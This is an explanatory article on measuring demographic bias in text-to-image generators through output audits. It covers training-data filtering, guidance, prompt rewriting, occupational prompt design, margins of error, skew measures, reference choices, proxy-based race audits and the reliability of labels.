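# Detecting bias inherited from training data by testing the outputs of image generators

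## What does an output audit test, and where can a skew come from?

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and the people in their pictures often follow social patterns that no user asked for. An output audit measures those patterns without examining the inside of the model or its training data. The auditor chooses prompts, generates many images from each and counts who appears in them.

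Suppose an auditor enters "a photo of an engineer" one hundred times and gets ninety pictures of people who look like men. The prompt is neutral, meaning that it does not state the attribute being measured, in this case gender. The result is a skew, a measured imbalance in who appears in a set of images. An imbalance can appear, grow or vanish at almost every step between a web page and the picture on the auditor's screen, so the auditor cannot tell from the count alone which step produced it. Auditors often conclude that the training images taught the program to draw men, and they may well be right. In that case the skew is at least partly an inherited skew, one that reproduces an imbalance in the images and captions from which the model learned.

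### From web pages to a training set

The best documented example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022. It learned from parts of LAION-5B, an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the German non-profit LAION. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text and used that text as captions. Alt-text is the words that a page's author attaches to an image in case it cannot load. Screen readers also read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages.

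People wrote these captions for web pages, not to train a model. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which examines how such datasets are made, reports that a large share of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for alt-text. Schuhmann and colleagues also warn of captions that contain product tags or keywords for search engines. A photograph of a woman inspecting a bridge might carry the caption "engineer", or "female engineer", or her name, or the name of her firm. Only the first of these links her picture to the word "engineer" alone, as it appears in the auditor's prompt. A skew can therefore enter on the web through who gets photographed and through what the captions mention. The share of women among all the engineers pictured online may differ from their share among pictures captioned simply "engineer".

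Developers then filter the data, removing images from the training set before training for safety or quality. Raw web data needs heavy filtering because it contains spam, duplicates, unsafe material and captions that do not match their images, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Schuhmann and colleagues, the LAION team, first dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. For the main cut they used OpenAI's CLIP model, which converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the two belong together. The cosine similarity of the lists measures the match and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The team removed English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. The filtering removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs,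 leaving just under 6 billion.

Filtering out that much can change who is in the dataset. If CLIP scores the caption "engineer" slightly higher beside a man than beside a woman in the same pose, the filtered set will hold a larger share of men than the web did. The open dataset's contents also depend partly on the roughly 400 million pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP and never released.

Safety filters can have a similar effect. If a filter against sexual images removes more pictures of women than of men, it leaves fewer women in the training data for every occupation where it errs. Researchers have tested for this experimentally. LAION's team tagged most of the offensive material and left users to remove it, while commercial developers tend to remove it themselves.

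CompVis, the research group that developed Stable Diffusion, narrowed the data further. According to its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, it trained the model first on LAION's English-language portion and then on 170 million high-resolution images. For later versions, the group continued training on images that an automatic estimator had scored above 5 for aesthetic quality. "The training data" can therefore mean the web, the raw pairs, the filtered pairs or the high-scoring subset from the last phase of training, and the proportion of women among engineers may differ in each. In 2024, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered in LAION-5B, LAION released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). A search of that version covers a slightly different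 collection from the one used to train the first Stable Diffusion models.

### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. In Stable Diffusion the encoder is again a version of CLIP, which CompVis used pretrained and did not change while training the generator. In a survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) treat the encoder as the first point at which bias enters the model. If its numbers for "doctor" are already close to its numbers for "man", the rest of the system starts from a representation of a doctor that is skewed towards men. This skew comes from CLIP's training data, so a search of LAION would not find it.

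The drawing itself works by removing noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper by Robin Rombach and colleagues on which Stable Diffusion rests, sets out the method. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first shrinks each training picture. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, the compressed form is a grid of 64 by 64 with four values each, a forty-eighth of the original numbers. The training program adds random noise to this grid, and a second network estimates the noise from the noisy grid and the encoded caption. Training adjusts that network so as to make the following quantity small, on average over all images, captions and amounts of noise:

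‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, z_t is the noisy grid, t is the amount of noise, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of ε.

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting a little of the estimated noise each time, until an image remains that fits the prompt. *CoCoNO* (2024), a paper on choosing better starting noise, describes the usual method, which is to draw that noise at random from a normal distribution. A number called the seed fixes the draw, so repeating a run with the same model, prompt, settings and seed gives the same picture, while changing the seed gives a picture of a different engineer. The pictures from one hundred seeds are therefore a random sample of those the model can make from one prompt, and the auditor's count has a sampling error like that of an opinion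 poll. Luck is not a serious explanation for ninety men in a hundred, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce ninety or more men less than once in ten quadrillion such audits.

Suppose that 75% of the training images captioned "a photo of an engineer" show men. A network that reached the lowest possible training error, with exact sampling, would draw men about 75% of the time for that caption, reproducing the imbalance without increasing it. When the outputs are more skewed than the stated reference distribution, usually the training data, the difference is called bias amplification. If the audit found 90% men in this example, the amplification would be 15 percentage points.

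Smith and colleagues attribute amplification to the noise-removing network, which they say exaggerates the skews in the data to minimise its training objective. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a network that minimised the objective perfectly would match the data's proportions. The exaggeration must come from imperfect learning or from the way the system samples images.

Most users of Stable Diffusion run it with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates by a chosen factor. The sample code from CompVis sets this factor to 7.5, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. Guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better, but it can also make them more typical. Suppose men and women are equally common in the training images overall, "engineer" accompanies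 men three times as often as women, and nothing else about the pictures matters. Without guidance, the odds of a man are three to one, or 75%. In the ideal case, a guidance factor of 2 squares those odds to nine to one, so 90% of the output shows men. Real samplers follow this arithmetic only loosely, so it can't predict their actual output (at 7.5 it would leave practically no women). But it shows how a setting that a user can change in one line of code might turn a moderate imbalance in the data into the 90% that the auditor measured.

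Compression may also contribute to the skew. Smith and colleagues argue that the autoencoder keeps the features that dominate its training images and can lose rarer ones, such as particular skin tones or facial structures, which no later step can restore. If so, compression would affect how people look more than how many women appear.

A neutral prompt such as "engineer" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, but a photograph of an engineer's face will show something of each. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) write in *A Friendly Face* that the model has to "fill in the blanks", and that it does so from the cultural associations it picked up in training. They discuss two remedies that Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran had proposed. A system could respond to an ambiguous prompt with an ambiguous picture, such as an engineer seen from behind, or with a varied set of pictures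 that covers the possibilities. Only a set can show that variety. A single image of a male engineer is a good response to the prompt and is not evidence of a skew, so auditors generate many images.

The same openness makes the exact wording of a prompt important. "Engineer", "engineer in a hard hat" and "software engineer at a desk" may draw on different groups of training images, with different proportions of men. An auditor who tries only one phrasing may mistake the model's response to it for how the model depicts the profession in general.

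### The product around the model

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the auditor's prompt before it reaches the text encoder, following standing instructions from the developer called a system prompt. OpenAI tells developers that its image tool revises prompts automatically "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a separate field. In its own example, a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf gains a sentence that makes both animals "cute and friendly" and the style heartwarming. The language model can also add that an engineer is a woman, or a man in his forties with glasses. The image model will then follow the revised prompt, so the resulting skew, or the absence of one, comes from the rewriting.

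OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety documentation for a September 2026 image model, describes policy checks that refuse some requests before they reach the model and a monitor that examines both the inputs and the finished image. Output blocking, which withholds a finished image when a check flags it, can skew a sample if the check flags one group more often. But blocking can explain only a limited amount of skew. If a model drew equal numbers of men and women, the monitor would have to withhold eight of every nine pictures of women before men made up 90% of what remained, and an auditor who logs failed requests would be unlikely to miss that. Prompt rewriting has no such limit, because one added word can change every image in the set.

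Rewriting prompts can also hide a skew. If a model has learned to draw engineers as men nine times out of ten, but a language model first writes "a female engineer" into half of all requests, the audit would find a near-even split and miss the imbalance in the training data. Output counts alone therefore can't prove whether the data was balanced or skewed.

### Why auditors test outputs, and what they can compare them with

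For most products, nobody outside the company can count the engineers in the training set, though that would be simpler than sorting through so many possible causes. OpenAI describes its training data as information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Readers can't tell from that description how many of the engineers are women. Large image-text datasets were already being kept secret in 2022, when Schuhmann and colleagues gave that secrecy as their reason for building LAION-5B. They presented it as the first chance for outsiders to audit a dataset of that size.

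Outputs also matter in their own right, because they are what people see. OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. An output audit can directly test whether such a product shows the public mostly male engineers, whatever the cause.

The auditor also needs a baseline to compare the count with. If 90 of 100 pictures of engineers show men, that is 40 more than equal shares would give. Compared with workforce statistics, the surplus is smaller wherever most engineers are men, and compared with the training data it might be 15 or zero. Smith and colleagues treat the first two comparisons as different ideas of fairness. Demographic parity means equal numbers, and proportional representation means pictures that mirror the real world. Neither comparison shows where a skew came from. A generator could match the workforce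 exactly and still have amplified a skew in its training data, if women made up a larger share of engineers in the data than in the workforce.

Only the comparison with the training data can test whether a skew was inherited, and secrecy usually rules that comparison out. The auditor then has to infer the cause from the images. If 90 of 100 images show men, that is evidence of a skewed training set to the extent that a skewed set would be more likely than a balanced one to produce that count, after allowing for the effects of wording, rewriting, blocking and sampling. In the Stable Diffusion model card, CompVis instead reasons from the data to the outputs. It notes that the training captions were mainly English and that communities using other languages are probably underrepresented, and gives this as the reason why white and western cultures are often the default in the outputs. The explanation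 is plausible, but the card contains no measurement to support it. Others can search Stable Diffusion's training images and captions, but with a closed product they have only the outputs.

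## How is an occupational prompt audit run?

An occupational prompt audit is an output audit whose prompts name a job but don't specify gender, race or age. The auditor has to choose the jobs, write the prompts, fix the model and its settings, and label the people in the images before counting anything. Gupta and Brown did this for four versions of Stable Diffusion in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) and described nearly every choice they made. They combined 20 occupations with 5 prompt templates and 20 random seeds, which gave 100 images per occupation and 2,000 per model.

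### Choosing jobs and writing prompts

The choice of jobs largely determines an audit's overall figure. An auditor who tests only surgeons, pilots and mechanics will get mostly men even from a generator that mirrors the workforce exactly, so a useful list ranges from male-dominated to female-dominated work. The list in Gupta and Brown runs from construction workers, 4% of whom are women in US government figures, to preschool teachers, at 95%. They sort the jobs into ten historically male and ten historically female ones, but oddly place scientists (48% women) in the male group and cleaners (46% women) in the female group. The models drew cleaners as men in 80 to 92% of images, which raises one of the paper's main results, that 57.6% of the images for "female" jobs showed men. Without cleaners, the figure would be about 54%.

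*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) added a group of jobs that neither gender dominates. A software tool wrote 25 prompts for these jobs, 25 for male-dominated jobs and 25 for female-dominated jobs. In US labour statistics, the three groups averaged 50%, 81% and 17% men, respectively. The balanced group is useful because a generator that draws mostly men for those jobs cannot simply be reproducing the workforce's gender split.

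If auditors choose prompts by looking at what the model draws, the average skew they measure doesn't show how the model handles ordinary prompts. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 whose neutral images leaned towards a stereotype in one model, Qwen-Image. The selection suits their purpose of testing whether an explicit request can overcome a model's default. When they drew new images for 300 of the kept scenes, 61.2% leaned the same way again, against 8.7% of 300 rejected scenes, so some of the scenes were probably kept by chance.

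Next, the auditor writes several templates and puts each job into all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Gupta and Brown used "a photo of a {occupation}", "a headshot of a {occupation}" and three others that mention work or a workplace. All five are neutral, and the job title has to be neutral too. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), a test of how 92 occupations look in different settings, includes "waitress", which can't be used to measure gender bias because the word already specifies a gender.

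Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used a different prompt template for each model. They asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, for "a portrait of" a person and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" one, because those wordings produced the best faces. This made the pictures easier to label, but differences between the two models could come from the wording.

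### Generating and labelling the images

The auditor records the exact model version and keeps the settings constant. Gupta and Brown ran all four models with 30 noise-removing steps, a guidance factor of 7.5 and images of 512 by 512 pixels. The same settings can suit some models better than others. Stability AI designed SDXL, one of the four, to make images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so the smaller size might explain part of its result. The auditor has less control over commercial systems and should also record the date when testing them. Contreras tested 13 commercial systems through their programming interfaces between July 7 and August 1, 2025, listed each version, and described the results as a snapshot.

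Only the seed varies between images of the same prompt. Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 seeds for every job. This makes comparisons between jobs more precise, because each job starts from the same random noise. But if those seeds happen to skew towards men, they may do so for every job on the list.

Some requests produce no image, and the auditor has to count those too. In Contreras's test, Amazon's Titan Image Generator refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly for figures of authority. All nine came from the male-dominated group, leaving it with 16 images instead of 25. Men made up 48.5% of Titan's images overall. If Titan had drawn the missing nine with the same share of men as the rest of their group, the overall figure would have been about 52%. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image more often, for 21.2% of the neutral requests that Dai and colleagues sent it.

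Auditors also discard some images. For each prompt, Naik and Nushi kept the first 50 images in which software detected a person. They dropped jobs such as garbage collector, for which the models tended to draw bins and trucks. Their results therefore apply only to jobs that the models illustrate with a visible face.

A person or a classifier then assigns each figure a perceived gender or race, and any labelling errors carry over into the count. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace for this, a face-analysis program that sorts faces into men and women.

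### How precise is the count?

For a share p among n images from one prompt, the usual 95% margin for sampling error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 50 of 100 images from a prompt show women, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points. The share over a very long run of images from that prompt therefore probably lies between about 40% and 60%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images.

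Small samples can make a model look more biased than it is. Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2's share of women came within five percentage points of the US workforce share for only eight of 43 jobs. But with 50 images per job, the margin of error is up to 13.9 points. For a job that is half women, a generator with exactly the right long-run share would miss the five-point band about half the time. Sampling error probably explains some of the 35 misses, but it can't explain all of them.

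The usual formula for the margin of error is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in all 100 of its images of programmers, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never draw a woman. The Wilson score interval, which is more reliable at these extremes, allows for up to 3.7% women. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

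Both intervals account only for random variation between seeds. A thousand images from one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt but almost no information about how the model responds to others. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports on 3,200 images that two commercial models made from four prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90% of the time for "an individual", but for "someone" it drew women 72.5% of the time. An auditor who generated a thousand images of "an individual" would have had a margin of error of less than two percentage points, but would have been badly mistaken about how the model depicts an unspecified person.

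Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the same problem for tests of language models, where the tester may ask one question many times. If prompts take the place of questions and images the place of answers, the variance of the average share over n prompts, with K images from each, is

(V + S/K)/n

Here V is the variance between the prompts' true shares, and S is the average variance of a single image within a prompt. Extra images per prompt shrink only the S/K term. In Miller's example, the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Generating two images per prompt instead of one cuts the estimate's variance by a third, and generating four cuts it by half, but no number of images can cut it by more than two-thirds. An auditor who uses a single prompt to estimate the average over all prompts of that kind has a standard error of at least 29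 percentage points, however many images the model generates.

Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI testing. In an image audit, m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ measures how similar in gender images from the same prompt are, from 0 (no more similar than images from different prompts) to 1 (always the same gender). Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent images. If ρ is 0.1, 100 images from one prompt give about as much information as nine images from nine different prompts, and 1,000 images from one prompt give about as much as ten.

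Gupta and Brown give a 1.8-point margin for each model's 2,000 images, calculated as if the images were independent. That is reasonable for a claim about these twenty jobs in these five wordings. A claim about jobs in general needs a wider margin, because the sample is only twenty jobs and the share of men can differ widely between them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in 35% of its images of nurses and 100% of its images of programmers. If the shares had a standard deviation of 25 points across jobs, the margin would be about 11 points. Their interval for all 8,000 images, 75.1% to 78.7%, is puzzling because it isn't centred on the estimate of 76.4%, and the same formula would give only about 0.9 points on either side.

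Kolli and colleagues resample whole occupations. A program randomly draws a new list from the original occupations, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on which jobs were on the list.

For a fixed number of images, Miller's formula favours many prompts with few images each. Contreras used one image per prompt from each model, and *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports one Midjourney image for each of 67 occupations in each of two prompt styles. Such an audit can estimate a model's average across jobs, but it can't show how often the model draws engineers as women, because it has at most two images of an engineer.

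### Measures of skew

Suppose an invented generator draws 20 images for each of five jobs.

| Job | Women in 20 images | Share of women | Difference from equal shares | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 | 0% | −50 points | 0 |
| Engineer | 2 | 10% | −40 points | 0.47 |
| Cook | 10 | 50% | 0 points | 1 |
| Nurse | 18 | 90% | +40 points | 0.47 |
| Receptionist | 20 | 100% | +50 points | 0 |

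The simplest measure is the share. Over all 100 images it is exactly 50%, although only the cooks are balanced. Subtracting the reference from the share gives the difference, which can also cancel out when averaged. Here the five differences average zero, while their absolute values average 36 points. Contreras found a similar pattern in one of the 13 models he tested, Runway's Gen-4. Its overall share of men was the lowest of the 13 at 46.7%, which looks near-perfect, even though it drew men in 96% of images for male-dominated jobs and 4% for female-dominated ones.

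Normalised Shannon entropy measures how evenly the images spread over k categories:

−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/log k

where pᵢ is the share of category i, and an empty category adds nothing. The result is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 when the shares are equal. For the engineers, −(0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9)/log 2 comes to 0.47. The measure is handy for race, where a single share can't summarise four or seven categories. It ignores direction, however, so the engineers and the nurses get the same score. It also has equal shares built into it as the ideal, which an auditor who prefers another reference may not notice.

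Entropy depends on whether the auditor pools the images from different jobs before calculating it. In the table, the pooled images score the maximum of 1, while the five separate scores average 0.39. Pooling also affected the results of a study by Kolli and colleagues, who report concentration (1 minus the normalised entropy) for 30 attributes such as gender, clothing and camera framing. When they changed a plain prompt to one that placed people in a scene unrelated to their job, pooled concentration rose from 0.452 to 0.499, but the average within each job fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Small samples also make entropy estimates too low, so they cut their groups to equal size before comparing the averages within jobs.

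A cruder measure is the proportion of prompts that produce more than one category. In the invented data it is three out of five, or 60%, because the pilots are all men and the receptionists all women. This measure detects when a category is missing entirely, which averages tend to obscure. Naik and Nushi used the same idea for race and found that DALL-E 2 drew no Black people for 72% of the jobs. The result depends heavily on the number of images per prompt. If a model draws women 5% of the time for some job, 36% of audits with 20 images per prompt will find no women for that job, compared with fewer than 1% of audits with 100.

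### Choosing the reference

Equal shares, the workforce and the training data can give very different reference values. In another invented occupation, women make up 10% of the generated images, compared with 50% under equal shares, 16% of the workforce and 25% of the training images for that job.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Women generated | Difference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
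| Equal shares | 50% | 10% | −40 points | Do women appear as often as men? |
| Workforce | 16% | 10% | −6 points | Do the images match who does the job? |
| Training images | 25% | 10% | −15 points | Did the balance change between the data and the images? |

The numbers are plausible. Gupta and Brown use figures in which women are 16% of US engineers, and Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training data.

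In the invented occupation, women's share of the generated images is 40 percentage points below half. Of that gap, 25 points were already present in the training images and 15 arose later. The training images showed a larger share of women than the profession has, but an auditor who had only the workforce figure might conclude that they were probably about as male as the profession and that the model slightly exaggerates real life.

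If the 10% comes from 100 images, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. This excludes 50% and 25% but includes the workforce share of 16%, so the audit has not established a difference from the workforce. The same 10% from 400 images would establish one.

Workforce statistics need interpretation before they can serve as a reference. US figures separate janitors, about 29% women, from maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89%. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner" and admit that the right figure depends on which job the word brings to mind. Their 48% for "scientist" combines physicists, about 20% women, with psychologists, about 75%. The reference also depends on the country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) groups occupations by Finnish statistics and notes that some would change group elsewhere. In Contreras's test, the share of men in the same images of male-dominated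 jobs was 11.9 percentage points higher than in the US workforce and 8.5 points higher than in the global one. Contreras had language models look up these statistics and took the median of their answers, which adds another source of error.

The choice of reference is partly a value judgement, and auditors rarely justify it. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits often aim for equal shares without justifying that goal well. Their criticism applies equally to audits that use the makeup of the workforce as the reference, because choosing to match the real world is also a value judgement. They want authors to explain why they chose a target and what its drawbacks are.

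The main argument for equal shares is that images can change people's beliefs about who does a job, as user studies cited in the same survey found. A generator that copies an unequal profession may therefore help to keep it unequal. An equal target also avoids the problems with job titles and countries, at least for gender. For race, the target depends on the number of categories. It is 25% each with four and about 14% each with seven.

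Someone illustrating an article about hospitals today has reason to compare a generator's images with the actual workforce rather than with equal shares of men and women. A generator that drew half of all nurses as men would meet the equal-shares standard but differ by 37 percentage points from the US profession, which is 87% women. Gupta and Brown recommend the workforce comparison because it reveals such gaps. Naik and Nushi, who also used it, warn that a match would not prove a model fair, since the workforce itself reflects bias.

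The training data is a poor standard of fairness, because a model trained only on pictures of male engineers would match its data perfectly by drawing only male engineers.

Smith and colleagues also object that most auditors measure how far a generator's output is from a target without specifying how far is acceptable. Without a stated tolerance, a developer can present any improvement as proof that the generator is fair. The tolerance also determines how many images the audit needs. For an occupation split evenly between two groups, reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes about 385 images.

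A model can also show each group in the target proportion and still depict one group worse. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compares how four generators depict women and men in the same jobs. Women were less often shown working and more often idle or posing, while men were shown with the tools of the job, such as the hose or the gavel. Counting how many women and men appear doesn't detect this difference. The jobs where it was largest varied between generators, with rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.45, so an auditor can't assume that one generator's results apply to another.

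### Using surnames and places to measure race

Jobs are a rather imprecise way to study race, because their racial make-up in the United States varies much less than that of surnames and places. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds surnames and places as proxies, which are details that do not name a race but are statistically linked to one. The idea comes from US anti-discrimination law, where bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of discrimination by national origin, and refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial discrimination.

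In one audit, researchers chose the 50 occupations, 50 surnames and 50 places with the highest representation of each racial group in census data. The prompts asked for a person who works as a software developer, for example, a person with the last name Charles, or a person from Baltimore. Each prompt also specified a plain portrait in the style of an ID photo, which makes faces easier to classify but could also affect who appears. The researchers made 100 images per prompt with each of Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs, for a total of 45,000 images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and other, and its Hispanic/Latino labels were the least reliable.

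To compare each prompt's images with the census, Mucher and colleagues used the total variation distance:

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of group x in the images and Q(x) is its share in the census. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A distance of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 images would have to show someone from a different group to match the census.

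| Model | All prompts | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

Part of each distance is due to chance. A model that drew people at random in exactly the proportions 60, 19, 13, 6 and 2% would still score about 0.06 on average with 100 images. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow (0.309 to 0.320 for Flux), even though the distances vary a lot between prompts. Treating the 150 prompts as the sample would give a margin of error of nearly 0.03. With that margin, the difference between Flux and Imagen could be chance, but the gap between them and Stable Diffusion is far too large to be.

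Stable Diffusion's poor score depends partly on the choice of reference population. It drew more Asian people than the US census would suggest, which Mucher and colleagues note is closer to the world population. The US census isn't obviously the right comparison for a prompt such as "a CEO", which mentions no country. But Stable Diffusion also had the largest distance from the reference on prompts that name a place, such as a person from Baltimore, where US census data is clearly appropriate.

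Using a wide range of proxies also shows differences that an average would hide. All three models drew a smaller share of Black people than the census share for most prompts. Imagen came close where the census share was very low, as with the surname Chen, but fell short for every prompt where it was above 5%. The largest shortfalls were for surnames and places where it was above 40%. The classifier labelled 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 images as Black, so the model barely responded to surnames and places that should have changed who appeared. The census comparison can't show whether the training images lacked Black people from those places or whether the model failed to link them to the names.

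Mucher and colleagues choose not to say which distribution a generator should produce. They point out that only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and that a school might want pictures that reflect this or pictures that show a more equal future. They are also cautious because the US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". A public body that demanded a fixed racial mix from a supplier could therefore be breaking the law, while publishing measured differences is arguably safe.

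The researchers also measured skin tone and how much the faces resembled one another. Stable Diffusion, whose images differed most from the census figures, had the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average. Imagen's skin tones were the lightest and most uniform. In all three models, the images labelled Black resembled one another more than those of any other group did.

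## How reliably can gender and race be labelled in generated images?

People in generated images are not real, so an auditor has no true gender or race to check a label against. The auditor can only test whether people and programs label the same image the same way. They nearly always agree on perceived gender when the face is visible, but they disagree on perceived race often enough to change an audit's result. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), an audit of OpenAI's video generator, calls it "inherently impossible" to assess someone's gender or racial identity from appearance alone, and presents its labels as the perceptions of its annotators and of the software.

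### Four ways to label a picture

Researchers usually judge other labelling methods against human labels. In the Sora audit, three annotators labelled each video, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among their options, and the audit used the majority label. *EquiSteer* (2026), which tests a method for balancing who appears in generated images, reports a check in which two annotators labelled 600 images without knowing which ones the method had altered. Labelling everything by hand would have required about 20,000 judgements from each annotator, so the researchers used software for most of the labelling.

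Face classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace find a face, crop it and pass it to a network trained on photographs labelled by people. They are fast and consistent, but they can't label someone whose face is hidden, and they can only assign the categories they were built with.

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and it can label images without extra training. The auditor writes one caption per category, such as "A photo of a young person" and "A photo of an elderly person", and picks the category whose caption scores highest. The choice of captions can skew the result. To detect eyeglasses in SDXL's images, *EquiSteer* compared "A photo of a person" with "A photo of a person wearing eyeglasses". CLIP tended to favour the more general caption and missed about half of the glasses.

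Multimodal models are language models that also accept pictures, so they can answer a direct question about an image. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used three such models to label the people in an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. They gave the models a multiple-choice question with an option for unclear cases, and shuffled the answers because a model may tend to choose a particular letter. Even so, one model, LLaVA-1.6, hardly ever chose the option for a picture containing both men and women.

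### How far do the labels agree?

Two people who guess at random between "man" and "woman" will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of pictures and each calls half of the people men, kappa is 0.8. If each calls 90% of the people men, chance agreement rises from 50% to 82%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between samples with different mixes of people.

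Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label 648 images, chosen to cover all the labels their own classifier assigns. On race, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.654 with each other and an average kappa of 0.638 with the classifier, so the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. That is a weak standard of reliability, because a kappa of 0.654 means the annotators disagreed on roughly 30% of the images if the seven race categories and "unclear" were about equally common.

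How much labelling errors matter depends on which groups a claim compares. The annotators disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 19 raters, who identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A finding that a generator draws almost no Black people can hold despite these errors, but a finding that it draws 8% Latino people when the reference is 12% probably can't, because relabelling a few borderline faces would close the gap.

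In the 648 images, the classifier and the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a person's gender was visible, but never about whether someone was male or female. The classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, while the annotators chose "unclear". Contreras checked the multimodal judge in his 13-model audit against one human rater on 140 images. They disagreed on five, typically because something obscured the face, and in those cases the human was more willing to guess. The judge only classified people as men or not men, so it could group people of unclear gender with women.

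| Labellers compared | Source | Perceived gender | Perceived race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Girrbach and colleagues | Not reported | κ = 0.654 |
| Person and classifier | Girrbach and colleagues | No male–female confusion | κ = 0.638 |
| Two people | *EquiSteer* | κ = 0.98 to 1.00 | κ = 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Person and GPT-4o | *EquiSteer* | 99–100% agree | 83–95% agree |
| Person and CLIP | *EquiSteer* | 97–100% agree | 48–55% agree |
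| Person and multimodal judge | Contreras | κ = 0.92 | Not measured |

In this table, the race labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched one annotator's on about 95% of the pictures and the other's on 83 to 86%, while the two annotators matched each other on only about 80%. *EquiSteer* concludes that GPT-4o can stand in for human annotators, but the model may simply divide the groups the way one of the two annotators did.

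### How labelling errors change the count

Two error rates determine how far a count of women is off. Sensitivity is the share of women whom the labeller correctly calls women, and specificity is the share of men whom it correctly calls men. The observed share of women includes the women it finds and the men it mislabels:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

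true share = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labeller classifies 10% of an audit's generated engineers as women, and it correctly labels 95% of women (its sensitivity) and 97% of men (its specificity). The corrected share of women is (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03), or about 7.6%. In 1,000 pictures, the labeller would correctly identify about 72 of the 76 women but mislabel about 28 of the 924 men, so more than a quarter of the pictures it counts as women would show men.

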